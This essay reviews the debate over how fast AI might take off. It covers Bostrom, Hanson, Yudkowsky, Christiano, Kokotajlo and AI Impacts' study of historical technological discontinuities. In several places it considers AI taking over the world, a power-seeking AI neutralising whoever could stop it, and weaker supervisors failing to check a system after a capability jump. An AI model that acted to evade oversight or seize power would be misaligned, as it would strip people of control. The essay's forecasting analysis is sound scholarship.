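Bostrom argued that recalcitrance might well be low around human level. Programmers might be missing one key insight, and finding it would take their AI from below human ability to far above it. An AI that had just learned to understand text could read everything people had written, and its owners could buy it much more hardware. But a commenter in Grace's reading group (*Superintelligence 6*) asked why an AI that could read so fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Similarly, if hardware is cheap and useful, developers will probably have bought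 a lot of it already.

The main objection to the formula is that nobody knew how to measure either term. Bostrom acknowledged that it was only qualitative until someone specified how to quantify intelligence, effort and recalcitrance. He noted that one could calculate recalcitrance from the effort and the resulting rate of improvement. But this figure only describes improvement that has already happened, and the argument for a fast takeoff depends on recalcitrance at levels of intelligence that no system has reached.

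Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, also complained about the missing units, and showed that constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth while recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence gives roughly linear growth. Benthall wrongly wrote that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom expected it to rise again once the easy improvements ran out. Benthall also tried to show that an AI can't do much to improve its own predictions by thinking alone. Once its calculations are exact and it runs as fast as its hardware allows, it needs better data and better machines from outside. Benthall did not consider this argument decisive. The limits are real, but they might lie far above human ability, and an AI with money and an internet connection could get both data and machines.

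### Hanson's doubts in 2014

When Bostrom's book came out, Hanson wrote that he still didn't understand why anyone expected a local explosion. He argued that it would require a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources to progress within weeks from a machine that one person with ordinary tools could usually beat to one that could take over the world.

To do this, the project would have to innovate faster than everyone else put together. Hanson asked where such an advantage would come from, when the rest of the world was already trying as hard as it could. Better software helps people write better software, but it helps people outside the project too. Secrecy would stop rivals from building on the project's work, but the project would lose the income from selling that work. He compared the idea to that of someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves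 iron and coal, and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

Hanson had these doubts because he saw the mind as a collection of modules, each good at something different. He thought a system that could innovate across a wide range of fields would need thousands of good modules, more than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could improve. He also said, in a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016), that the more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving any one of them. If a task passes through 100 modules and each takes 1% of the time, making one twice as fast saves only half a percent of the total.

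Hanson also had another explanation for some of his opponents' evidence. Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, quotes a passage from *The Age of Em* in which Hanson wrote that believers in an intelligence explosion point out that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. This might suggest that intelligence is a single thing that an AI could have much more of. Hanson thought the pattern would appear even if mental modules varied independently, because most tasks use many modules and so share some.

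The argument is strong if engineers have to improve the modules one at a time, but much weaker if a few learning algorithms can produce them all, because improving those algorithms could then improve every module at once. Open Philanthropy's notes also describe this possibility. The following year, the two sides argued about a program that played Go.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between human players. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new program began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. It chose its moves using a search guided by a neural network, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict those moves and the winners of the games. The updated network made the search stronger, which produced better games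 for the next round of training.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was stronger than Master, the version that had defeated Ke Jie, the top-ranked human player. It used one neural network instead of the two in earlier versions, and ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee.

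Two days after the announcement, Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that the result favoured his side. DeepMind had discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and ended up with a better player. In Yudkowsky's account, Hanson had expected the need for such accumulated content to prevent rapid progress. A single laboratory had succeeded with a simple design, without buying specialised parts from a large market of other AI companies. In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being so far ahead that the contest was no longer interesting. Yudkowsky had expected recursive self-improvement to produce gains that fast, but these had come without it. He wrote that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against its speed.

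Hanson replied that he had never claimed people had already found every simple and powerful tool. Computers could already sort lists and fit straight lines to data far better than any person, using simple methods that work in many fields, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such method. He thought most useful software solves problems through complicated combinations of simple tools. He also thought progress averaged over all the tasks in the economy had been slow enough that human-level AI might still be centuries away.

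Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about content, at least for Go. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine always needs a lot of human knowledge to master something difficult. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can produce millions of games and learn from each one. A machine can't practise running a company or testing a drug in the same way. Yudkowsky accepted that Go was a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, but he doubted that a machine that had overtaken centuries of human play in three days would be slow to learn about the rest of the world.

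The result was weaker evidence about foom itself. People designed AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm, and the system got better at Go without getting better at designing such algorithms. Its rapid progress therefore didn't show the return on reinvestment that Yudkowsky had tried to define in 2013. It also didn't show how long one laboratory could keep such a lead, because DeepMind published the method in *Nature* as *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Hanson thought the best evidence would be the complexity of the most capable broad systems, and in 2017 the best example of one was the human brain.

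## 2018–2020: The case for continuous takeoff

Hanson's doubts about foom depended on seeing the mind as thousands of parts that people have to improve separately. In *Takeoff speeds*, published four months after the exchange over AlphaGo Zero, Christiano (2018) defended a gradual takeoff without that assumption. He thought claims about the messiness of minds distracted from the simpler argument that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a machine before they can build the machine itself.

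At about the same time, Grace's group, AI Impacts, collected the opposing arguments. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* covers eleven reasons to expect a jump when AGI (artificial general intelligence, with roughly the full range of human abilities) arrives. The group found none of them convincing but considered the question open.

### What the definition measures

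Christiano counted a takeoff as slow if world output completed a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling began. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling to finish before the first two-year doubling began. Output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, compared with roughly 3% a year now. Christiano thought that AI able to produce growth of 50% a year would arrive years, rather than months or decades, before AI able to produce 100%. He described a fast takeoff as one in which growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between, and he put its probability at about 30%.

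A fast takeoff in this sense would be nearly unprecedented. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over an interval four times as long. One likely case was between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, when farming was spreading.

Whether a takeoff passes the test depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. Suppose AI does the same work as people, so their outputs can be added together. People produce a constant 1 unit a year, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 unit to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced 1/81 of a unit and the total was about 1.01. Output therefore grew by 98% in those four years, just short of the doubling that a slow takeoff requires. If human output also grew by just 1% a year, the takeoff would count as slow. Other growth rates give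 less borderline results.

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling starts (human output = 1) | Growth in total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2 | 185% |
| 3 times | 1 | 98% |
| 4 times | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 times | 0.125 | 12.5% |

At fourfold growth the four-year doubling never comes first, even though AI output follows a smooth curve. A takeoff can therefore be fast by Christiano's definition without any jump in technology. The example also leaves out how people and machines make each other more productive. If a lawyer and an AI get more done together than they would separately, output rises earlier and the takeoff is more likely to count as slow.

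### The slightly worse machine

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. It would provide almost as much economic growth and military power as the better AI.

Christiano backed this up with an economic argument. If a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise $5 billion for an AI that could merely transform the world, because the owner would have had six months of enormous profits. He expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily, so he doubted that any project would find such an opportunity that others had not already taken.

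AI Impacts had a related answer to the argument that smooth technical progress can make a technology suddenly more useful when it crosses some threshold. For example, a boat that improves steadily becomes worth much more once it can reach the next island. But if people know that a threshold is valuable, they will pay a lot to reach it. Suppose guns fire at 100 metres a second and would be a hundred times more useful at just over 500. Manufacturers will work on faster guns even if each one costs nearly a hundred times as much to make. Bullet speed may then jump, but buyers get only slightly better value for money. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since they brought a jump in explosive power per kilogram but no obvious jump in explosive power per dollar. The group described this argument as theoretical and didn't know how well the evidence supported it.

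The gun example works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is. A laboratory that doesn't know which experiment will produce a far more capable AI can't spend in proportion to that AI's value, and may develop it cheaply. Christiano's second step is also weak, because two machines with almost the same design can have very different effects. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued at length over this step, which Yudkowsky considered invalid.

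Christiano and AI Impacts treated steady progress as the normal case, and expected anyone who predicted a jump to explain why AI would be different. By 2018 AI Impacts had verified only about five advances in any technology that equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. A more typical jump was in computer chess, where the best program of 2007 was a bit over five years ahead of the trend.

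The count leaves out measures that start from zero. The first scooter of a new brand raises the number of those scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress on that measure. AGI might also bring an entirely new ability that is powerful from the start, just as the first aeroplane was 40 feet wide rather than the width of an atom. AI Impacts replied that if a new ability matters, it will also show up in something people were already measuring, such as how well a company turns resources into profit. Jumps in those broader measures are rare.

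### Humans and chimpanzees again

Yudkowsky's best evidence for a jump was still the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Christiano answered that natural selection had favored chimpanzees that were good at surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, which takes little skill at designing tools or passing on knowledge. Humans are clearly better even at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, but by a much smaller margin. In his view, evolution steadily improves whatever it selects for, while other abilities can change very suddenly. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to rise steadily.

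He accepted that the comparison would be worrying if evolution had been selecting mainly for technological ability, because it would then suggest that tripling an AI's compute and making a few small adjustments could make it radically more powerful.

Christiano also argued that his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the comparison. Suppose someone initially gives a 10% chance that intelligence arrives in jumps. If it doesn't, they think there was still a 25% chance that evolution would select for technological ability only late and produce the same difference between species. The difference is then at most four times as likely if intelligence arrives in jumps, so the 10% can rise to no more than about 31%. This reasoning is sound, but the result depends on the 25%, which is hard to estimate fairly when everyone already knows how human evolution turned out.

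Differences among humans are harder for Christiano to explain. John von Neumann's brain was about the same size as an average person's, yet he was far better at mathematics and technology. Evolution had been selecting both of them for the same things. A reading group whose notes appear in *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* (2019) thought this made a stronger case for a jump than the difference between humans and chimpanzees did. Christiano agreed that his answer was somewhat weaker here, because evolution has come closer to selecting humans for technological skill.

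AI developers might also resemble evolution more than Christiano's argument allows. They can train a system only on things they can measure, such as how well it predicts the next word of a text, and the abilities they care about may appear as side effects. Christiano granted that abilities often appear suddenly within a single training run. He thought this wouldn't happen to the field as a whole, because many groups are always looking for whatever makes AI more useful. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay devoted to criticising his answer about chimpanzees, ends up only slightly more favourable to a very fast takeoff.

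### A missing insight

A single discovery might still turn weak AI into strong AI. Christiano thought discoveries like that had been uncommon in the history of technology, and he asked believers in a fast takeoff for their best examples. In his view, the closest comparison was earlier uses of AI, which had depended relatively little on key insights.

The reading group in *Any rebuttals* suggested matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing, as an example. The group described a problem that would take a decade by the obvious method, and that four successive insights reduced to a year, a day and finally a second. Another participant replied that Strassen's algorithm, the famous theoretical improvement, is slower than the textbook method for most matrices of reasonable size. It was slower for every matrix that computers of the 1970s could multiply, and the gains were still small decades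 later, so a theoretical breakthrough can come years before it has any practical use.

AI Impacts considered the possibility that one simple algorithm accounts for most of intelligence. In support of this idea, evolution found intelligence fairly quickly, and the mental operations needed for Go might also be enough for many other kinds of thinking. If the algorithm is both simple and valuable, researchers could discover it in one or two enormous steps. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are still rare. It added that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, might already be the algorithm, in which case developers mainly need more hardware, which usually improves steadily.

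General intelligence may also have a threshold above which a mind can learn anything given enough time, rather than only particular skills. This seems natural to someone who pictures weak AI as a person with a handicap that shrinks until it disappears. Christiano replied that if generality is so valuable, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it as early as they can, so the first general AI would be weak in other ways. He thought researchers in 2018 could have built an AI that would keep learning without limit, but that it would have been too slow to be worth building. The reading group doubted that most AI researchers would agree, and pointed out that designers can't trade speed for generality if they don't know how to produce generality at any speed.

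Christiano said he didn't understand the argument that a mind might suddenly "click" and go from understanding little to understanding nearly everything. Gloor (2019), in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, tried to make it more concrete. He imagined copying a 12-year-old's mind onto computers and giving the copies a thousand years of subjective time to read the whole internet and do useful research. Gloor thought they would probably achieve little. Copies of the same person at 19 might also fail, but they might do extremely well, because they could divide up the work sensibly and change their plans as they learned. Gloor thought the ability to organise one's own learning could appear quite suddenly between those ages. An AI just above that level could learn from the internet selectively, and each thing it learned would help it choose what to read next.

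Gloor offered this as an intuition, and it is hard to test on people because no one can spend a thousand years reading. But he described an ability that could go from nearly useless to extremely valuable with a slight improvement.

Gloor also argued that a takeoff could look sudden without any threshold. If developers release a new system every two months and progress near human level is fast enough, each release could be far more capable than the last. A project two months ahead might then have a decisive strategic advantage even though the underlying progress was continuous.

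### Feedback, copies and deployment

Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. Before an AI is great at improving itself, some AI will be mediocre at it. The mediocre one would already speed up research, so the acceleration would begin earlier and build up gradually.

This gives the order of events but not the time between them. Fermi's reactor was also almost able to sustain a reaction before it could do so, but that stage didn't last for years. If AI is mediocre at improving itself for only a month, that stage contributes little to a slow takeoff, and any four-year doubling of output has to come mostly from other uses of AI. Concluding that the stage will last longer requires evidence about the return on research effort, which he didn't estimate in the essay. AI Impacts also lacked that evidence. It argued that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast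 enough to dominate the world, but said it would change its mind if measurements pointed to very fast growth.

AI Impacts also thought that the ease of copying software could make an existing jump bigger, but didn't think it could start one. Once a developer has trained one AGI, it would have enough machines to run a huge number of copies, because finding the right design probably takes much more computing power than training it, and training takes much more than running it. But all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines without causing a jump, because those machines already had a slightly worse one.

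Other arguments for a sudden jump concern the moment when AI catches up with people. A driverless car has to be good enough at every part of driving before it can replace a driver, and by then it may be far better than any driver at noticing cyclists. Likewise, AGI might already be superhuman at most things when it first matches people at everything. AI Impacts answered that people and machines can usually share the work, as drivers did when they used computers to navigate long before computers could drive. This answer is weaker when the machine's advantage is speed, since a driver can't borrow a computer's fast reactions. The group also doubted that human ability is a single level for AI to pass, because people vary a lot and machines overtake them at different times in different tasks.

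The remaining worry was that AI might improve faster than people could put it to use, so that the effects of several generations would pile up and arrive together, like the sound waves in a sonic boom. Christiano agreed that weak AI takes a long time to deploy and that powerful AI would take very little, but he expected deployment times for intermediate systems to fall between the two. The reading group replied that companies might hold back their best systems to protect their secrets, in which case the economy could show little sign of what those systems could do.

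### MIRI's answer

MIRI didn't publish a full reply in these years. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* contains first reactions from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who was then MIRI's executive director. Yudkowsky was grateful for AI Impacts' list and thought it had greatly improved the debate. But he didn't see how saying that evolution hadn't selected for scientific ability answered the fact that human ancestors had become good at science so quickly.

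Soares thought "discontinuity" was usually a misreading of his position. He expected different groups to build AI in different ways, with each system improving along its own curve. Some curves would be very steep when the system first started working. Google's search engine, for example, had improved steeply as it went from not working to working a little. A new system might sometimes "blow past the entire edifice of human knowledge in an afternoon". DeepMind had produced its later Go programs by rebuilding the design so that it learned much faster, rather than by training the old program a bit longer. For Soares, the question was whether most progress would come from improving existing systems or from new ones with steeper curves.

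Grace replied that this was what she meant by a discontinuity. How smoothly a single system learns matters only if the finished system is much better than the one before it. Her reply removes much of the apparent disagreement about words and leaves a factual question about how far each new kind of system outperforms the best existing one.

In *Any rebuttals*, Rob Bensinger, who handled research communications at MIRI, gave two further reasons for the disagreement. Some people at MIRI suspected, as Yudkowsky had in 2008, that computers were already more powerful than AGI would need (known as a hardware overhang). MIRI staff also thought AGI was more likely to depend on new insights. In what he called an unfair caricature, Bensinger compared the two sides to people in the early twentieth century guessing at the power of a nuclear bomb, with one side imagining an improved version of TNT and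 the other a small sun.

AI Impacts argued that if extra hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would already be using a lot of it. This argument is good if the algorithms are already known, but if AGI needs a new algorithm, developers could have plenty of hardware before they have a way to use it well.

### What continuity changes

By 2019 some participants thought the debate's terms had become confused. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, objected that people were treating "continuous" as if it meant "slow". In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), he sorted the competing definitions by criteria such as whether takeoff is local, how long it takes, what shape the curve has and whether one party ends up with a monopoly.

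Sammy Martin, another writer on LessWrong, tried in 2020 to isolate the effect of continuity. Martin thought both sides already agreed that progress would be extremely fast once AI matched people at everything, but disagreed about the years before that. A jump required some level of ability below which self-improvement fizzles out and above which it keeps going.

Martin looked at when technologies improve suddenly. Early guns were better than crossbows in some ways and worse in others, and they improved through many separate inventions. Powered flight came suddenly because few people were working on it, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons came suddenly despite enormous effort, because a chain reaction needs many things to be right at once. If AI was as valuable as both sides believed, it was unlikely to suffer from lack of effort, so the case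 for a sudden jump depended on AI also needing many things to be right at once.

Martin illustrated the disagreement with a hypothetical AI that perceives the world, understands language and accumulates knowledge well, but manages its own thinking poorly. On Martin's reading, Christiano would expect this AI to be fairly capable, while MIRI would expect it to be far less capable than one with every ability.

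Martin then compared two takeoffs that are about equally fast, one with a jump and one without. If developers plan to use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, a large jump could ruin the plan, because the supervisor wouldn't understand the system it was supposed to check. Without a jump, each generation could supervise the next even if the generations were only days apart. Martin still thought calendar time mattered more overall. A reader replied that jumps matter more for choosing between approaches to alignment, because a jump determines which approaches can work at all. The reader was right about methods that depend on supervision by weaker systems, but calendar time matters more for governments.

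### Can one project still win?

Christiano was among those who replied to Kokotajlo's argument that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in a gradual takeoff. Kokotajlo had assumed that the project with the most secret innovations of its own could use the most innovations overall. Christiano objected that companies also use each other's private innovations by buying each other's products. A project that refused to sell anything would have less to spend on chips, energy and data, and would soon fall behind projects that traded. He also thought these inputs contributed more to AI progress than conversations among a few brilliant people.

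Kokotajlo eventually found a different mistake, which none of the critics seemed to have noticed. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead of rivals who discover 100 a year. If the whole field speeds up so that the rivals discover 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months, and it would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

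Kokotajlo compared competing AI projects to two cars joining a motorway. If they accelerate in the same way and one started three seconds earlier, the distance between them grows but the gap remains three seconds. If a strong wind, representing public research, pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. A leader that makes only a small part of the field's progress will therefore find it hard to keep its lead, measured in years.

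The correction weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Power might depend on how many ideas ahead a project is, in which case a shorter lead in time matters less. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

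### The case against output as a measure

In 2020 Kokotajlo also argued that economic growth was the wrong way to measure takeoff. He thought people should care most about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Growth is a result of better AI and can arrive years after it. He compared using growth to forecast AI to using global temperatures to forecast fossil fuel use.

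The delays could easily differ. Companies have to build products and spread them through the whole economy to raise world output noticeably, whereas an AI seeking power only has to neutralise whoever could stop it. AI might therefore visibly change the world and frighten people for several years, and the point of no return might still come before growth sped up. That takeoff would be gradual in most ways that matter for preparation, but it would fail Christiano's test.

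Kokotajlo's historical example was European conquest. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. He thought it was already fairly clear which part of the world would be dominant. Yet the industrial revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and world growth didn't really take off until around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on such comparisons, but this one shows that a large shift in power can come before a large rise in growth.

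Output is also hard to measure when technology changes quickly. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI can make cheaper and half on goods that it can't. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, a fixed basket of goods costs 55% of what it did, so the same spending buys 82% more. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the same spending still buys only about 100% more, even though those goods are a thousand times cheaper than in the first case.

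Kokotajlo preferred to judge a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. He asked whether there would be smaller disasters to serve as warnings, whether the people in charge would understand the risk, whether power would be spread among several groups, how varied the AI systems would be, and how strange the world would already have become. These conditions are closer to what governments and researchers need to know, but are much harder to turn into testable forecasts. Christiano wasn't persuaded. He expected AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions existed.

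## 2015–2021: AI Impacts' search for historical jumps

The case for gradual progress relied on the claim that large jumps in technology are rare. AI Impacts tried to find out how rare by searching history for sudden advances and measuring their size. The project began in 2015 and took about five years. According to its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the group wanted a starting estimate that people could raise or lower using evidence about AI itself.

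### Collecting cases

AI Impacts asked the public for examples, and Hsu (2015), in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, reported that it was paying between $50 and $500 for a good one. At that point it listed only two jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress: nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. The researchers also posted questions on Facebook and Quora, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected around ninety suggestions and had not finished with about fifty of them by December 2019.

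AI Impacts had to decide what to measure for each suggestion. A better cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, might change how much a worker cleans in a day, what the cleaning costs, or how many workers get hurt. The choice depended heavily on the available data. AI Impacts left out measures that someone could construct just to contain a jump, such as one shop's weekly deliveries of seltzer to Grace's street. It also ignored things nobody is trying to improve, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

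### Turning a jump into years

The researchers compared each new record with the trend up to that point. They first judged whether earlier progress looked more like a straight line or an exponential curve, then calculated its average rate. If progress seemed to have sped up, they waited for two fast results in a row before starting a new trend.

Suppose a machine's output had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new model now produces 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts would subtract the five years that have passed and record a discontinuity of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a field that makes no progress for a century and then returns to its old trend in one jump would show no discontinuity.

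The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a real example. Between the early 1840s and 1909, the fastest passenger ships sped up from about 11 knots to about 26, a gain of roughly 0.22 knots a year. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots. At the ships' rate of improvement, gaining the extra 80 knots would have taken about 361 years. Subtracting the nearly ten years since the last record gives the 351 years that AI Impacts reports.

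The group called discontinuities of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and longer ones "large". It called a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point clearly departed from an established trend. This excluded many apparent jumps because the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to extrapolate. For example, a Tibetan bridge from 1430 seemed to be more than 2,000 years ahead of its time, but the group had only a few very old records from before it.

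### Ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reported results for 37 trends, although its summary and the project's main page both give the number as 38. It found ten events that had produced large, robust discontinuities, and another 53 that had produced smaller or less certain ones, only five of which were robust.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Approximate years of earlier progress |
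|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 8,500 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,300 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 230 |
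| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 350 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | 500 |
| A copper-based ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Warmest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

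Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT per kilogram to twice that of TNT. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram. The figure of 7,000 years assumes that explosives had been improving by a steady percentage. A straight line through the same data would put the bomb millions of years ahead of the trend.

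AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump to the enormous gap in energy between atomic nuclei and chemical bonds. This weakens the example as support for Yudkowsky's comparison of a self-improving AI to Fermi's reactor. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, pointed out that the reactor involves a different discontinuity. How quickly one pile of uranium goes from inert to highly reactive doesn't indicate how far the first bomb surpassed TNT.

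The bomb was much less impressive per dollar. AI Impacts estimated that, in 2014 prices, an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development. TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton around 1920. These estimates are rough, and the price of TNT doesn't include the rest of a conventional bomb, but they suggest that the first nuclear weapons were no cheaper than TNT for the same explosive power.

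This gives gradualists some support. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that cost may improve more smoothly than power per kilogram, because people care about cost and work hard to reduce it. But physicists mostly came to think a bomb was possible only from about 1939, and within a few years, according to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, the United States had spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on it. There was no long period in which people considered building a bomb and decided it was too expensive. Cost per ton also leaves out much of the bomb's military importance, which was that a single aircraft could destroy a city.

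The telegraph case shows how much the size of a jump can depend on the choice of measure. Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The first cable took about 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message and failed within weeks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* records a jump of 2,085 years for messages of 140 characters, a somewhat arbitrary length. It might have recorded no progress for messages longer than about 1,400 words, which a ship would have carried faster.

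The *Great Eastern*, a steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing along a curve steeper than an exponential, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s if it had continued. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The ship was also a commercial failure, and its owners never filled its holds. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

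### Famous inventions that didn't qualify

Penicillin is widely considered one of the great breakthroughs in medicine, and one of its main early uses was against syphilis. Grace reports that American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin could plausibly have been in wide use. Penicillin was the latest in a series of rapid improvements in treatment. The previous drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked nearly as well for patients who took it, but it was much more unpleasant. Not long before that drug, doctors had been treating syphilis with mercury or by deliberately giving patients malaria.

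Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but AI Impacts considered the data too poor to call this finding robust. Two obscure gins from earlier in the century may have been much bigger advances. American cotton production was growing just as fast before Whitney's gin as after it.

### What the jumps have in common

Jumps were most common in product features that weren't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend, including less certain ones, in 16 such trends, and 0.7 in the other 22. The three measures closest to overall value for money had none. This fits the gradualist idea that progress is smoother where people care more, but those three were also especially hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed some.

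Several jumps happened when a technology that had been improving steadily crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as an ocean liner. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes then got faster for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic record, because none could fly far enough. When one finally could, the record jumped to reflect all those improvements at once. Only people who looked solely at that record had no warning. The first intercontinental missile was a similar case, and Grace thought that someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump.

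Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace warned that this was a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a sudden advance would be a reason to expect further fast progress rather than a pause in which to adapt.

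Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the investigation, later wrote in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first laser, for example, had little practical use. Nuclear weapons were the clearest exception. When a reader objected that one of the first bombs surpassed every conventional bomb despite its very simple design, Korzekwa replied that it contained about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium. Its designers had every reason to get it right the first time, whereas the inventors of the laser could experiment cheaply. By the same reasoning, the first very powerful AI is more likely to be weak in important ways if developers can afford to build many versions of it.

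### Has the economy ever jumped?

AI Impacts also checked Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff against estimates of world output going back well before the invention of farming. An exception would be output doubling in *n* years without having earlier doubled in 4*n* years or less.

The clearest exception was between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. The other was the preceding 6,000 years, over which output also doubled. A slow takeoff would have required an earlier doubling within 24,000 years, but AI Impacts estimated that one would have taken about 45,000 years at the previous growth rate. The industrial revolution wasn't an exception, because the economy had already been speeding up.

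The two exceptions in twelve thousand years both came during or after the spread of farming, one of the few changes that Hanson counted as a new mode of growth. If AI brings another such change, the rarity of exceptions is weaker evidence against a fast takeoff, because there are very few relevant cases and one of them includes exceptions. Estimates of prehistoric output are also too uncertain to support very precise conclusions.

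### From history to AI

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends it investigated. The researchers were looking for trends likely to contain jumps, so 32% isn't the chance that an ordinary technology will have one. They described their results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Sempere judged that 12 of them (24%) had seen a big discontinuity, and guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gave 8%. Sempere then raised the estimate to about 30% for AI, but admitted having no principled method for the adjustment. Sempere's sample was fairer, but the judgments were looser and came mostly from reading Wikipedia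 articles. They also differed from AI Impacts' on important cases. For example, Sempere counted the European printing press as a big discontinuity, whereas AI Impacts thought the data on book prices were too uncertain to tell.

AI Impacts had verified about five jumps of more than ten years by 2018, and by 2020 it counted 15 robust ones. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. She expected further corrections to add or remove no more than three of the ten largest. At least one case study, *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), still contained known errors in 2023, according to a notice on its page, but AI Impacts didn't think they affected the conclusion.

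Gradualists and believers in sudden takeoff can both cite the investigation accurately, because it gives very different base rates for different questions. Large, robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or about 2% over twenty years, which makes a jump in AI look improbable. But such jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. That second figure is more relevant to whether AI will reach a particular level, such as human ability, during a jump, and one in seven is too high to ignore.

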